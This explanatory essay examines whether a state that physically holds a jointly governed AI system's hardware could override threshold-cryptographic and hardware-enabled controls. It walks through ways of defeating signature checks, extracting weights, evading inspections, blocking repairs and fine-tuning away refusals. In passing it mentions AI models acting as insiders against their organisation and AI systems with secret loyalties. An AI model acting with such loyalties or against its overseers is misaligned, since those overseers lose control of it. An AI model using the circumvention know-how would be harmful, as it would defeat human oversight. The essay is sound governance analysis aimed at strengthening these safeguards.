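# Why physical possession of AI hardware can override cryptographic multi-key control

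## What it means to share control of an AI system

Shared control of an AI system means that no single party can train, run or change the system without the consent of others. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls this "shared model governance" when every party has to agree. Many proposals require only a quorum, the minimum number of parties who must approve an action. Each party holds a cryptographic key, which is a long secret number, and the designers intend the system to work only when enough parties have used theirs.

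Suppose three states, A, B and C, have jointly paid for an AI system strong enough to change the balance of power. Each has one key, and they have agreed that any two of them must approve the system's use. All the machines are in A, perhaps because electricity was cheapest there. A is the holder, meaning the party with physical control of the machines. A seizure occurs if A takes sole control of what it had agreed to share. The question is how much protection B's and C's keys would provide if A's government attempted a seizure.

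*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research organisation Forethought, sketches an arrangement much like this one. A treaty organisation with nine founding countries would build AGI, meaning AI able to do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and half the data centres. The project would encrypt the model and give each founder a part, so that unlocking it would take two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches for the data centres. Both measures are meant to guard against the United States taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists. According to a footnote in the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, the United States might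 well refuse the kill switches.

### Models and machines

A modern AI model consists mostly of weights, which are billions of numbers that are combined with an input in a fixed way to produce an output. Training sets these weights. A program feeds the model enormous quantities of text or other data, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats. Training runs on accelerators, chips specialised for this kind of arithmetic and housed by the thousand in data centres. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives two examples. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights, on 16,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, with 671 billion weights, on 2,048 H800s (a variant with slower links between chips) in 56 days.

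Running a finished model takes far less than training one. The operator needs the weights in readable form and enough accelerators to hold them. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training that adjusts existing weights, lies in between. Developers use it to shape how a model behaves, including what it declines to do, and others can use it to undo that work. As *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out, an adversary who obtained the weights could strip out the safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version.

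The weights also take up little storage for what they cost to produce. At two bytes each, 405 billion numbers come to about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one commercial storage drive. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering. The machines, however, are bulky and need constant attention. During one 54-day stretch of the Llama 3 run, Meta counted 466 interruptions, between eight and nine a day, and traced 78 per cent of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware faults. It is therefore hard to see how the three states could seal the data centre in A and leave it alone. Technicians have to go in, and in the example they are probably A's.

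Harack, Trager and colleagues observe in *Verification for International AI Governance* that verifiable controls are easier to place on computing hardware than on data or algorithms, because hardware is a physical asset. Many proposals for shared control therefore begin with the chips, but the chips have to be located on someone's territory.

### Why anyone would share

The main reason to share control of an AI system is fear of what one party could do with it alone. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. It describes three dangers: a few people could gain exclusive access to the AI, an AI workforce could be loyal only to an institution's leaders, and AI systems could have hard-to-detect secret loyalties. According to the paper, the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials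 and the leaders of AI projects, who already have some authority over the machines.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how a state's early lead in AI could speed up its development of still better AI, until rival states cannot catch up and even their nuclear deterrents lose force. Rivals who see this coming may prefer to attack while they still can. This gives A its own reason to share control, because B and C have less cause to bomb the data centre if they believe they will keep a say over the system. But a promise to share will do little to persuade them if A can drop it whenever it likes.

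Aarne and Petrie list a mutual veto over training or deployment as one remedy. They value it for the leverage it gives states that are behind, and do not expect states to use it regularly. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had already described using multi-signature cryptography to divide the "start switch" for large training runs among several parties, as a speculative measure for extreme scenarios. It also raised the objection that a veto gives enormous power to every party that has one. A two-of-three quorum reduces this problem because no state can block the other two. However, B and C can then outvote A about machines on A's own soil, which might lead A to reconsider the agreement.

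### The case from possession

A key is a number, and country B cannot stop a processor in country A just by keeping its key secret. A device or program must check whether the required parties, such as two of three, have approved an action, and stop the processor if they have not. Country A has the device that enforces this rule.

On this argument, A can get around the scheme without breaking any cryptography, even if secret sharing and multi-signature schemes do everything their designers have proved. If approval takes the form of a signature, some component inside A checks the signature and opens or closes a gate, and A can try to remove the gate. If the weights are encrypted, they have to be decrypted somewhere before they can be used. (Some methods compute on data that stays encrypted, but *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists their use for shared control as a matter for research.)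 Readable weights therefore exist inside A's borders from the first approved use onwards. A then has to extract them from a chip, but it needs nothing more from B or C to do so. B and C have only their keys and can do nothing without them, so on this view the scheme binds them but not A.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) favours hardware-based controls, but it notes in a footnote that a remote off switch cannot safely depend on sending a stop command, because the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the device and could block it. A kill switch in B's capital is therefore of little use to B if its signal must travel through A's cables. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that manufacturers do not typically design commercial chip security to withstand a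 well-resourced attacker with physical access. *AI Security Priorities* adds that even the most advanced protected environments for running a model depend on dozens of components, and that a compromise of any one of them can expose the weights.

### The case from hardware that fails closed

In reply, one can grant that a device does the enforcing and propose building one that A cannot defeat. It must fail closed, meaning that the machine stops when permission is missing or something looks wrong. Blocking messages from abroad then doesn't help A, because the machine stops whether permission is refused or never arrives.

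Petrie and colleagues describe such a design. Each accelerator sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which can monitor what goes in and out and encrypt whatever leaves. Model weights can leave only in a form that other approved devices can read. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it wipes the secrets inside and can also blow microscopic fuses, permanently disabling the accelerator. The guarantee processor can require a fresh update at intervals, such as every three months, and block the accelerator if none arrives. A quorum of states can control the rules it enforces. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of small security blocks spread through each chip, each checking for current authorisation, so that an attacker cannot bypass the checks by removing a single part.

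If engineers get all this right, it hardly matters where the machines are. On the day of the seizure, A would acquire buildings, a power supply, a file it cannot read, and accelerators that are useless without permission and ruin themselves when opened. A could still make or buy unrestricted chips and start again. Aarne and Petrie accept that a state able to produce its own chips could leave an agreement this way, but only gradually, which would give the others a chance to react. They also note that no state currently has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips.

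Nobody has this hardware yet. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and think that meeting a very high standard of physical security could take several years. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years of work. More than two years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still found a substantial but narrowing gap between the checks that cloud companies use now and checks that would resist a state with physical access. The argument from possession is therefore strongest when applied to today's machines, while the argument for hardware relies on machines that somebody may build. Both sides accept that B's and C's keys restrain A only while some piece of equipment can withstand A, but they disagree about how long that would be.

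### Covert and overt adversaries

How long a device must resist attack depends on what A is willing to be seen doing. Security engineers call anyone who tries to get around a mechanism an adversary, even if they are not otherwise an enemy. CNAS distinguished minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and Petrie and Aarne base their design goals on the difference between the last two. A covert adversary breaks the rules only if it expects not to be caught, while an overt adversary breaks them openly and accepts the consequences.

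Secrecy limits how many people a cheat can involve. A company evading its own government's rules can use only a few trusted employees, because any of them may talk. Petrie and Aarne cite the Volkswagen emissions fraud, in which dozens of employees took part, as one of the larger known cases. They think a state working in secret might use hundreds of specialists. A state that has openly broken a treaty might use thousands, and once it found a weakness, it could make the attack routine and repeat it on many accelerators.

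Inspections can catch covert tampering, up to a point. Aarne and Petrie give a formula for spot checks on newly made devices. If inspectors examine a random fraction *p* of them, and *n* are compromised, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When inspectors examine one device in a thousand, someone who has altered 1,000 devices has a 63 per cent chance of being caught, but someone who has altered only one has a 0.1 per cent chance. They estimate that escaping a licensing scheme might mean modifying thousands or millions of accelerators, while stealing secret data such as the weights might take only one. Sampling alone is therefore a much better defence against licence evasion than against data theft.

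The formula doesn't matter when A breaks the agreement openly, because A has already revealed what the inspectors would have found. Petrie and Aarne conclude that a device meant to verify what a state has done only needs to show traces of tampering, since a state willing to break the agreement in public would simply stop taking part in verification. But if the device is meant to guarantee what a state will do, it has to disable itself before an attacker gets through. Otherwise the owner can make the commitment today and physically remove it later. Shared control requires this kind of guarantee. B and C would like to know if A used the system alone, but the purpose of the arrangement is to prevent A from doing so.

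A state can also act covertly for years before it breaks the rules openly, perhaps for only a week. Aarne and Petrie worry about a government that secretly discovers a flaw that lets it unlock a very large number of devices quickly, and then withholds its signature from any change to the rules. It would be the only state no longer bound by them. In the example, B and C could approve a repair without A, since two signatures suffice, but they would still have to get it installed on machines in A.

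### The decisive window

Petrie and Aarne want to make circumvention not worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances, which is a lower standard than perfect security. It is still hard to meet for a system that can alter the balance of power, because the gain from a single success might be very large and might be permanent. A needs sole use of the system only for long enough to secure an advantage that B and C cannot reverse, whether by disarming them or by pulling so far ahead that they never catch up. A could then lose the system, or B and C could build another, without undoing that advantage. The decisive window is the period in which sole use could bring such an advantage.

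Aarne and Petrie consider this possibility and largely set it aside. They reason that if states can check one another's compliance almost in real time, the decisive act would have to be over very quickly, perhaps within hours, and in April 2025 they did not find that particularly plausible. This is a fair point about detection, but B and C can know within minutes that A has expelled their inspectors and still need weeks to agree on a response. A has until an effective response is in place to complete the decisive act.

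The paper's wider case that agreements would be stable also assumes a situation unlike the example, with two blocs that can each go back to racing if the other defects. It finds that both would rather keep the agreement if the first to defect has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning and both see at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in an unrestrained race, provided that neither values victory much more than the existing balance. In the example, B and C have no machines to race with. Unless they can build or borrow some, or destroy A's, A's chance of winning looks higher than 75 per cent. The hardware therefore has to resist A for as long as B and C need to do one of these things. A device that holds out for a month is good protection if they can act within that month, but it only postpones the seizure if they need a year.

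## What threshold cryptography guarantees

Threshold cryptography is the family of methods that split a secret or a signing power so that only a quorum can use it. In the simplest form, if a key is split between A, B and C, A can learn nothing about the key from its own share alone, however long it computes. A device, by contrast, may resist A's attacks for only a month or a year.

### Splitting a secret

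Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to divide data into *n* pieces so that any *k* of them easily reconstruct it, while *k* − 1 pieces reveal nothing about it. When *k* is 2, the method needs only a straight line, because it takes two points to determine one.

Suppose the secret is 5. A dealer, whom all three states trust for this one task, picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line f(x) = 5 + 3x. The secret is the line's height at x = 0. The dealer gives A the height at 1, B the height at 2 and C the height at 3, and does all the arithmetic modulo 17, which means that numbers wrap round to 0 after 16, as on a clock with 17 hours. The shares are:

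- A: f(1) = 8
- B: f(2) = 11
- C: f(3) = 14

(None of these numbers is large enough to wrap. A fourth party's share would be 17, which becomes 0.)

If A and B pool their shares, they see the line rise by 3 in one step, so they go back one step from A's 8 and find 5. A and C see it rise by 6 in two steps and reach the same answer. The parties can also find the secret without working out the slope. A and B can compute 2 × 8 − 11 = 5, and B and C can compute 3 × 11 − 2 × 14 = 5. The multipliers depend only on which parties take part, not on the secret.

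On its own, A knows only that the line has height 8 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 8. If it were 6, the slope would be 2, and if it were 12, the slope would be 13, since 12 + 13 = 25, which wraps to 8. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so A's share leaves all 17 as likely as they were before. Without the wrapping, A could rule out any secret above 8 if the line sloped upwards. The same argument holds in real systems, which replace 17 with a prime number of nearly 80 digits to make guessing hopeless.

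Larger quorums use curves instead of lines. As *How to Share a Secret* explains, *k* points fix exactly one polynomial of degree *k* − 1, so a quorum of three needs a parabola. If all the parties must agree, addition is enough. To share the secret 5, the dealer could give A the number 12, B the number 6 and C the number 4, which add up to 22, or 5 modulo 17. Any two of these numbers reveal nothing about the secret.

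Shamir wanted to protect keys from accidents as well as thieves. If a fire destroys B's share in the two-of-three scheme, A and C can still recover the secret, and a spy who copies one of the two remaining shares learns nothing about the secret. But if the spy works for A and copies C's share, A can recover the secret alone.

The secret is also exposed whenever somebody puts it together. Shamir gives the example of a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a card with one share, and a signing device accepts any three cards, builds a temporary copy of the company's key, signs the cheque and destroys the copy. A dishonest executive needs two accomplices to forge a signature. The company must protect the device from alteration, but not from inspection between uses, when it contains no secret. A is in the position of a dishonest executive who looks after the device. That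 executive could change the device so that it keeps the copy, and after the next honest cheque would have the whole key and need no accomplices.

### Using a key that nobody assembles

Later methods avoid making the temporary copy. In a digital signature scheme, the owner of a private key uses it to sign a message, and anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature but not to produce one. In a threshold signature scheme, each party signs with its own share, and a simple calculation combines these partial signatures into one valid signature.

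The earlier line shows why this works. Suppose that signing means multiplying the key by a number that stands for the message, say 4. The full key would give 5 × 4 = 20, which wraps to 3. A computes 8 × 4 = 32, which wraps to 15, and B computes 11 × 4 = 44, which wraps to 10. Anyone can then apply the same multipliers as before to get 2 × 15 − 10 = 20, which wraps to 3, the correct signature. No one computed the full key, 5, at any point. The states can also create their shares jointly at the start, so that they need no dealer and the full key never exists anywhere.

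In this toy version, anyone could divide the signature by 4 and get the key. Real schemes use a kind of multiplication that nobody knows how to undo in a reasonable time. One of them, BLS, is common on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain together. The industry research paper *DVT Lite*, from Four Pillars, points out that these systems depend on BLS partial signatures adding up neatly, and that they would need a complete redesign if quantum computers broke BLS. Threshold signatures therefore lack the unconditional secrecy of Shamir's shares. This matters more for chips than for software because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, when a cryptographic method built into hardware becomes obsolete, somebody has to replace the hardware.

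Threshold decryption uses the same arithmetic to open a file. The weights are on a disk, encrypted with an ordinary file key. The file key is also encrypted, and the three states each hold a share of the private key that decrypts it. Two of them apply their shares to the encrypted file key and send the partial results to the machine that will run the model, which combines them to recover the file key. The states' private key remains in pieces, and they can use it again for the next model. But the machine now has the complete file key and uses it to decrypt the weights.

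### Permission and decryption

Keys can do two jobs in a shared-control scheme, and these fail in different ways. A signing key produces a signature that a device checks as permission, while a decryption key turns an unreadable file into a usable one.

A's accelerators don't need B's signature to compute or to use any readable weights on A's disks. While the device checks for B's signature, A can't forge B's approval. A could try to reuse an old approval, so each signature has to name a particular run or date, or answer a fresh random challenge from the device. Once A alters the device to skip this check, A no longer needs B's signature, even though it is still as hard to forge.

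Even after the alteration, A cannot produce evidence that B or C agreed, so it cannot pass off a seizure as a joint decision. Unaltered devices also still reject commands that lack a quorum. This second protection is very useful on a blockchain. Ethereum, one of the largest, relies on computers called validators to confirm transactions. According to FXStreet's *Buterin tips distributed validators to simplify Ethereum staking* (2026), Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin has proposed splitting a validator's key across several machines and using threshold signatures for everything the validator signs. An operator who tampers with one of these machines gains little, because thousands of other computers check the signature and ignore any message without a valid one. In the AI example, however, the device that checks the signature is in A, in the same building as the accelerators it is supposed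 to control.

A decryption key, by contrast, supplies information that A does not have. Suppose engineers train the model outside A and deliver it encrypted, and the states have never decrypted it. A can then alter every device in the data centre and still be unable to read the weights, because its single share is consistent with every possible key. This protects only a model that nobody has yet used in A. If the model is trained in A, the weights are in A's accelerators from the first step, and B and C depend on the equipment there to encrypt them before anyone makes a copy.

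After the first approved use, the protection depends on whether A managed to copy the readable weights. If it did, B and C can destroy their shares or change their keys, and A will still have the model. What they can still protect is any later model that A has not yet decrypted. This could be worth a lot if models are improving quickly, although A also has the machines to continue training the one it took. (Computing on weights that stay in shares would avoid the exposure, but at a heavy cost in speed.)

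The best arrangement would probably use both decryption keys and signing keys. B and C could keep the weights encrypted until a run starts and also require a signature before the accelerators do any work. A would then have to both defeat the signature check and obtain the weights.

### Two of three or three of three

In a scheme with *n* parties and a quorum of *k*, any *k* parties can act and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block. With two-of-three, any two states can act and any two can block. With three-of-three, all must agree, so any one can block. Forethought's sketch of a nine-country project requires six founders to agree to unlock the model, so any four can keep it locked.

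If the device works, three-of-three is a stronger defence against A than two-of-three. Under two-of-three, A already has one share and needs only one more. It could promise C a privileged place in the new order, threaten C, or steal C's share, and B could not stop it cryptographically. Under three-of-three, A would need to do this to both B and C.

Requiring every state's approval also lets any one state stop everything. *How to Share a Secret* describes threshold schemes as suited to "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", and warns that a veto for each member can paralyse the group. C could refuse to approve any use of the system until A and B gave it trade concessions. If C lost its share of a decryption key, nobody could open the stored weights again unless the states had kept another copy of the key, which would itself be a target. C could also prevent engineers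 from installing a fix for a flaw in the devices.

The parties can set different quorums for different actions. Petrie and Aarne suggest that different kinds of update could need approval from different stakeholders. The three states might require all three signatures for a new training run, but only two for a security repair. However, they may disagree about what counts as a repair. B and C might describe an update as a security fix when it also restricts what A can do, and a device cannot settle such a dispute by checking signatures.

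The effect of a veto also depends on what the machines do when the parties fail to agree. If the machines stop without a fresh signature, a party with a veto can switch them off by refusing to sign. If they continue under the existing rules until a quorum signs new ones, the veto can only block changes to those rules.

### Weekly signatures for all large hardware

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, proposed a scheme for stopping machines so that the world's available computing power could be cut by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment, giving humanity time to prepare for superintelligent AI. He preferred to rely on legal liability for AI harms, but said he would support the scheme if he became convinced that something more "muscular" was necessary.

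Buterin's scheme would put a trusted chip in each piece of industrial-scale AI hardware. The chip would let the hardware keep running only if it received three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them non-military. The same three signatures would work for every machine in the world because they would not name a particular device, so it would be impractical to keep one machine running without keeping them all running. Consumer hardware would be exempt. Buterin thinks that militaries are the most likely source of a catastrophe with superintelligent AI, and that governments would exempt their own militaries from ordinary safety rules. All-or-nothing signatures make such an exemption difficult. He calls the scheme a stopgap because a computation that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years.

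Requiring all three signatures makes sense for a pause, since any body that sees the danger can stop the machines by withholding its signature. It also makes accidental stops more likely. Suppose each body independently signs on time in 99 weeks out of 100. All three will then be on time in about 97 weeks out of 100, so late signatures will stop the world's large AI hardware once or twice a year. If any two signatures were enough, this would happen about once in 65 years. The bodies could avoid the problem by signing several weeks in advance, but a pause would then take several weeks to begin.

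The scheme works better against a runaway AI than against a seizure by A. B and C could not use it to stop only A's machines. They would have to persuade one of the three bodies to shut down the AI systems in hospitals, banks and laboratories everywhere, including those in B and C, and A could reasonably doubt that any body would do it. If A had secretly found a way round the chip, withholding the signatures would switch off every large AI system in the world except A's. Separate signatures for each country would let B and C target A, but they would also let two states attack a third by switching off its machines, a danger that Buterin's design avoids.

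### Rules that change by agreement

Petrie and colleagues propose guarantee processors, a design known as flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees). The design is more ambitious than a shared switch because the parties share control of the rules that the processors enforce. According to *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), states could set and update these rules through a multilateral, cryptographically secure mechanism, so that a device accepts only restrictions they have agreed on. For example, the rules might limit the number of operations in a training run or the size of the dataset, or require a current licence for certain computations.

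Petrie and Aarne's design requires a device to accept an update if and only if enough of the stakeholders named in advance have authorised it. An update can also change the conditions for accepting later updates. This is useful if a fourth state joins the agreement or a signing key leaks, but under a two-of-three rule, A and B could also sign an update that removes C from the list, and every device would correctly accept it. Aarne and Petrie propose a baseline set of rules that would act as both a fallback and a bill of rights. To protect C, these rules should include its place among the signatories and prevent an ordinary majority from removing it.

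The states also have to trust the processor that counts the signatures. If A's engineers designed it, B and C may suspect that it also responds to a secret command from A. They would have some reason for suspicion, since Aarne and Petrie cite long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. A hidden weakness in the physical defences might be even harder to find. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the parties develop a design together and justify each choice to one another. If the states cannot cooperate that closely, two rival blocs could each supply a security chip built to the same specification. All data would pass through both chips, and the device would lock if their outputs differed.

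The two-chip arrangement is a quorum in hardware. Nothing happens unless the outputs of both chips agree, so a secret command in one is useless as long as the other works correctly. The arrangement works best with only two blocs and would raise costs somewhat (Aarne and Petrie give the example of overhead rising from 5 to 10 per cent). The component that compares the outputs still needs a physical enclosure to protect it. Each bloc could build one enclosure, with one inside the other. This greatly reduces the risk from a dishonest manufacturer, but A can still attack the finished device once it is in A's data centre.

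### The mutual veto and the blocked repair

The mutual veto over training runs that Aarne and Petrie suggest would need the same machinery. Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. It puts multiparty cryptographic control of training runs in the lowest category, "speculative", meaning it has no clear path to implementation. No prototype exists. Hardware off-switches and flexHEG-based verification are one category higher, as needing research and development. So a chip that stops if it lacks permission to run is closer to existing than a way for several states to decide jointly whether to grant that permission.

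Threshold signatures already protect money on blockchains, so the signature mathematics can't be the obstacle. Ansari's open questions are how to manage the keys, who chooses the signatories, how much delay the approvals would add, and what happens when a signatory doesn't respond. The last question is awkward for B and C. If the system treats a week of silence as consent, A can cut C's communications and wait. If it treats silence as refusal, a government crisis in C can stop a training run that everyone supports.

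Delay may also be a bigger problem than it looks. A two-month run can easily wait a day for its first signature, but the Llama 3 run was interrupted several times a day. If every restart needs new approval, the signatories will have to be available day and night. If one approval covers all the restarts, the device must be able to tell whether A is resuming the approved run or starting a different one.

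The most troubling use of a veto is to block a repair, which Aarne and Petrie fear a state with a secret bypass might do. Suppose A has such a bypass, and engineers in B independently discover the flaw behind it and write a correction. Under a three-of-three rule, A can block the correction by withholding its signature. The devices then keep running the flawed version, as they were designed to do when a quorum is missing.

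A can hide its real reason by saying that B's correction contains a backdoor. B and C cannot treat this as an admission of guilt, because an honest government might fear the same thing. They could let A's experts examine every line of the update. The excuse would then become less believable each time A repeated it, but A might need only a few months.

One answer is to make the rules expire. Aarne and Petrie propose limited lifetimes for updates, partly to keep everyone up to date, and also consider extending those lifetimes when the parties disagree. If the current rules lapse on a fixed date and the devices then stop or fall back to a restrictive baseline, a state that blocks every replacement for the rules loses the use of its own machines, as does everyone else. An honest state with a doubtful objection would therefore have good reason to compromise before the date. A would certainly ask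 for an extension, which would weaken this pressure.

Expiry puts less pressure on a state with a bypass, since its machines can keep running after the date. But A would then find the bypass harder to hide. Ansari notes that infrared imaging can find data centres by their heat, and a site whose accelerators should all be idle ought to be cool. If it stays warm, B and C will have strong grounds to suspect a bypass. A would therefore have to decide before the date whether to shut down its machines with the others or break the agreement openly.

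## What the holder of the machines can do without the keys

Suppose A openly breaks the agreement, expels B's and C's inspectors, and keeps the technicians. It then has only its own key. A could keep using the copy of the model that is already running, take readable weights and run them elsewhere, alter the model, or use the accelerators for a different model. The shared keys obstruct some of these actions more than others.

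### Using the copy that is already running

To run a model at full speed, an operator loads all its weights into the accelerators' own memory. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up one terabyte. The chipmaker NVIDIA lists 288 gigabytes of memory for each of its current Rubin accelerators. The model needs four of them, because three hold only 864 gigabytes. Four hold 1,152 gigabytes, which leaves some room for the conversations in progress. At two bytes per weight, the model would need seven accelerators.

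A data centre has far more chips than one copy of the model needs. One rack of 72 Rubins has room for 18 copies of the one-byte model, and the 100-megawatt site in NVIDIA's specifications, with 40,000 Rubins, has room for 10,000.

If the model is running in A on the day of the seizure, two states have already approved its use and the machines have already decrypted the weights. A can then use the model immediately, without new chips, as long as it has access to the interface and people who know how to use it. The keys matter only if the accelerators require a fresh signature at intervals, and then only once the current permission expires.

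B and C might therefore want to approve what A asks of the model as well as whether it runs. Harris and Harris (2025) write in *America's Superintelligence Project* that operators of nuclear weapons decide little more than where to aim and whether to launch, while users of an AI system can type any instruction they like. They presume that a national project would want some way to validate these instructions, but leave open how it would work. With thousands of copies of the model working day and night, officials in B and C could not read every instruction before signing it. Software would have to do most of the checking, and if it ran in A, A could try to remove it too.

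### Taking the weights

A running copy is useful to A only while the machines keep working and any licence lasts, whereas readable weights on a disk have neither limit. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026), which covers models on devices outside data centres, distinguishes between an attacker who copies a locked model, one who recovers usable weights, and one who keeps querying the device. A can easily copy the locked model, since the encrypted file is on its own disks, but gains nothing by doing so because it needs usable weights.

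According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, copying the weights would be trivial for someone with unthrottled access once they are readable. A could then run the one-terabyte model on four Rubins without a licence check, or on 13 older H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) details what it would take to prevent this. Security Level 5 (SL5) is meant to withstand the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable cyber powers. The draft compares such an operation to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion. It aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029.

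Under the standard, weights are readable only inside "Weight Enclaves", networks that each occupy a single site and have no outside connection. The accelerators there run only signed code. They decrypt data inside the chip and encrypt it again before the host computer can read it. Tamper protection has to cover the computing cores and memory as well as the stored keys, because the data is unencrypted during computation. Sensitive operations on the weights need two authorised people, and the operator can enforce this by splitting a key between them.

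Hardware also caps the rate at which data can leave an enclave, so that a theft would take too long even if nobody noticed it. The draft doesn't specify the cap, which depends on the model's size. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte would take between 11 and 12 days to leave, and at a tenth of that rate nearly four months. But the cap applies only to the network connection. The standard allows larger transfers on encrypted disks, and in the example A's guards decide who carries a disk out of the building.

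The standard's main limitation for shared control is that it relies on a trustworthy site owner. The adversaries it considers are foreign states and insiders, meaning employees (or AI models) that act against the organisation. The organisation itself decides which actions need two people and how low to set the cap, and its own security chief or site security manager accredits the facility. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. Self-certification may be good enough for a company that is afraid of spies, but in the example, A's government could order the cap raised and replace any official who refused.

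The protections inside the chips would survive such an order as long as A did not also control the code-signing keys. B and C should therefore insist that a quorum hold these keys. B and C would still depend on the chips resisting physical attack. Thiergart and colleagues note that in NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, the generation before Rubin, even memory isolation depends on a separate processor.

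*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) comes closer to what B and C need. It suggests keeping the weights at a few sites where another party can verify the security against insiders, and warns that protection against the most capable states could take many years to develop. *AI Security Priorities* suggests "secure weight modules", which would keep the weights in dedicated hardware and could support multilateral agreements.

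Reports of past thefts tell us little about how hard it would be for A to take the model weights, because they concern outsiders trying to get in and A already runs the building. It is also unclear how often such thefts happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, whereas Harris and Harris report lab insiders' claims that states were regularly stealing them.

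### One device or thousands

According to Petrie and Aarne, the holder may need to compromise only one device to steal model weights, but thousands or millions to escape a licence. The difference arises because stolen weights work on any suitable machine, whereas removing a licence check frees only the accelerator that contained it, so the holder has to repeat the attack on each one.

As an invented example, suppose that a physical attack takes one team a day, succeeds one time in five, and otherwise ruins the accelerator. If A wants the weights, ten attempts give it an 89 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8^10), and it can easily spare the ruined chips. If A wants to free all 40,000 accelerators, 100 teams will need 400 days, and only about 8,000 accelerators will still work at the end.

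One device may not be enough, because no single accelerator holds the whole trillion-weight model. If all the accelerators use the same file key, the key from any one of them will open the entire file. If each has a separate key for its own part, A may need four successes, which is still far fewer than 40,000.

The difference also shrinks if A finds a flaw in the software, since it may then be able to unlock every accelerator in the same way. Petrie and Aarne say the achievable scale of physical attacks depends on the success rate, the supply of equipment, and the time and cost of each modification. Designers can make all of these worse for A, which is a reason to think licences could withstand physical attack longer than secrecy does.

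A licence would then still be useful after a theft, because A would have the model but few chips to run it on. With 400 unlicensed Rubins, A could run 100 copies instead of 10,000. A hundred copies might be enough to find a weakness in B's military networks, but too few to replace a national research programme.

### Altering the model

Once A has readable weights, it can also fine-tune them. This takes more memory than running the model, because the training program stores several extra numbers for each weight. A common method uses about 16 bytes per weight in total, or 16 terabytes for a trillion weights, which fits in the 20.7 terabytes of memory in one Rubin rack. Lighter methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small addition to them, so they need little more memory than running the model. A would need examples of the behaviour it wants and a few engineers with fine-tuning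 experience. It could use the same methods to weaken the model's trained refusals.

The shared keys don't affect any of this, because A is working with its own copy on its own machines. B and C can only hope that the alterations go wrong. Fine-tuning can make a model less capable or less reliable, and A would be unwise to trust an altered model with a military operation before testing it.

Fine-tuning is harder if A cannot extract the weights and has to work inside the protected hardware. The *SL5 Standard* bans interactive programming in Weight Enclaves, and the accelerators there reject any program without a valid signature. If a quorum controls the signing key, A cannot start a new training program without first defeating that check. But A could still change the model's behavior without changing its weights, by giving it new standing instructions, documents or tools. A signature check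 on programs does not block these if the system treats them as ordinary input.

### Running or training a different model

Even if the encryption holds and A never reads the joint model, A still has the accelerators and can use them for something else. Only a licence check in the accelerators could prevent this, because the keys protect only the weights.

A's quickest option is an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. A could download it before the seizure and have it running within hours. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index combining many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October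 2026.

So A would fall less than a year behind the best published models. It might fall much further behind the joint model, since Forethought wants its international project to get far ahead by funding training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. The better the joint project does, the worse a downloaded model would be as a substitute.

A could also train a new model. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index, just below the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, which is more speculative, is 6.6 × 10^25 operations.

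Frontier models need more computation, though less than many people had assumed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10^26 operations to train. On LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) called this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

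According to NVIDIA, its 100-megawatt site can perform 7 × 10^20 operations per second at the 8-bit precision that some developers use for training. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of this, which is an assumption, the times are:

| Accelerators available | 5.8 × 10^24 operations (Kimi K2.5) | 10^26 operations |
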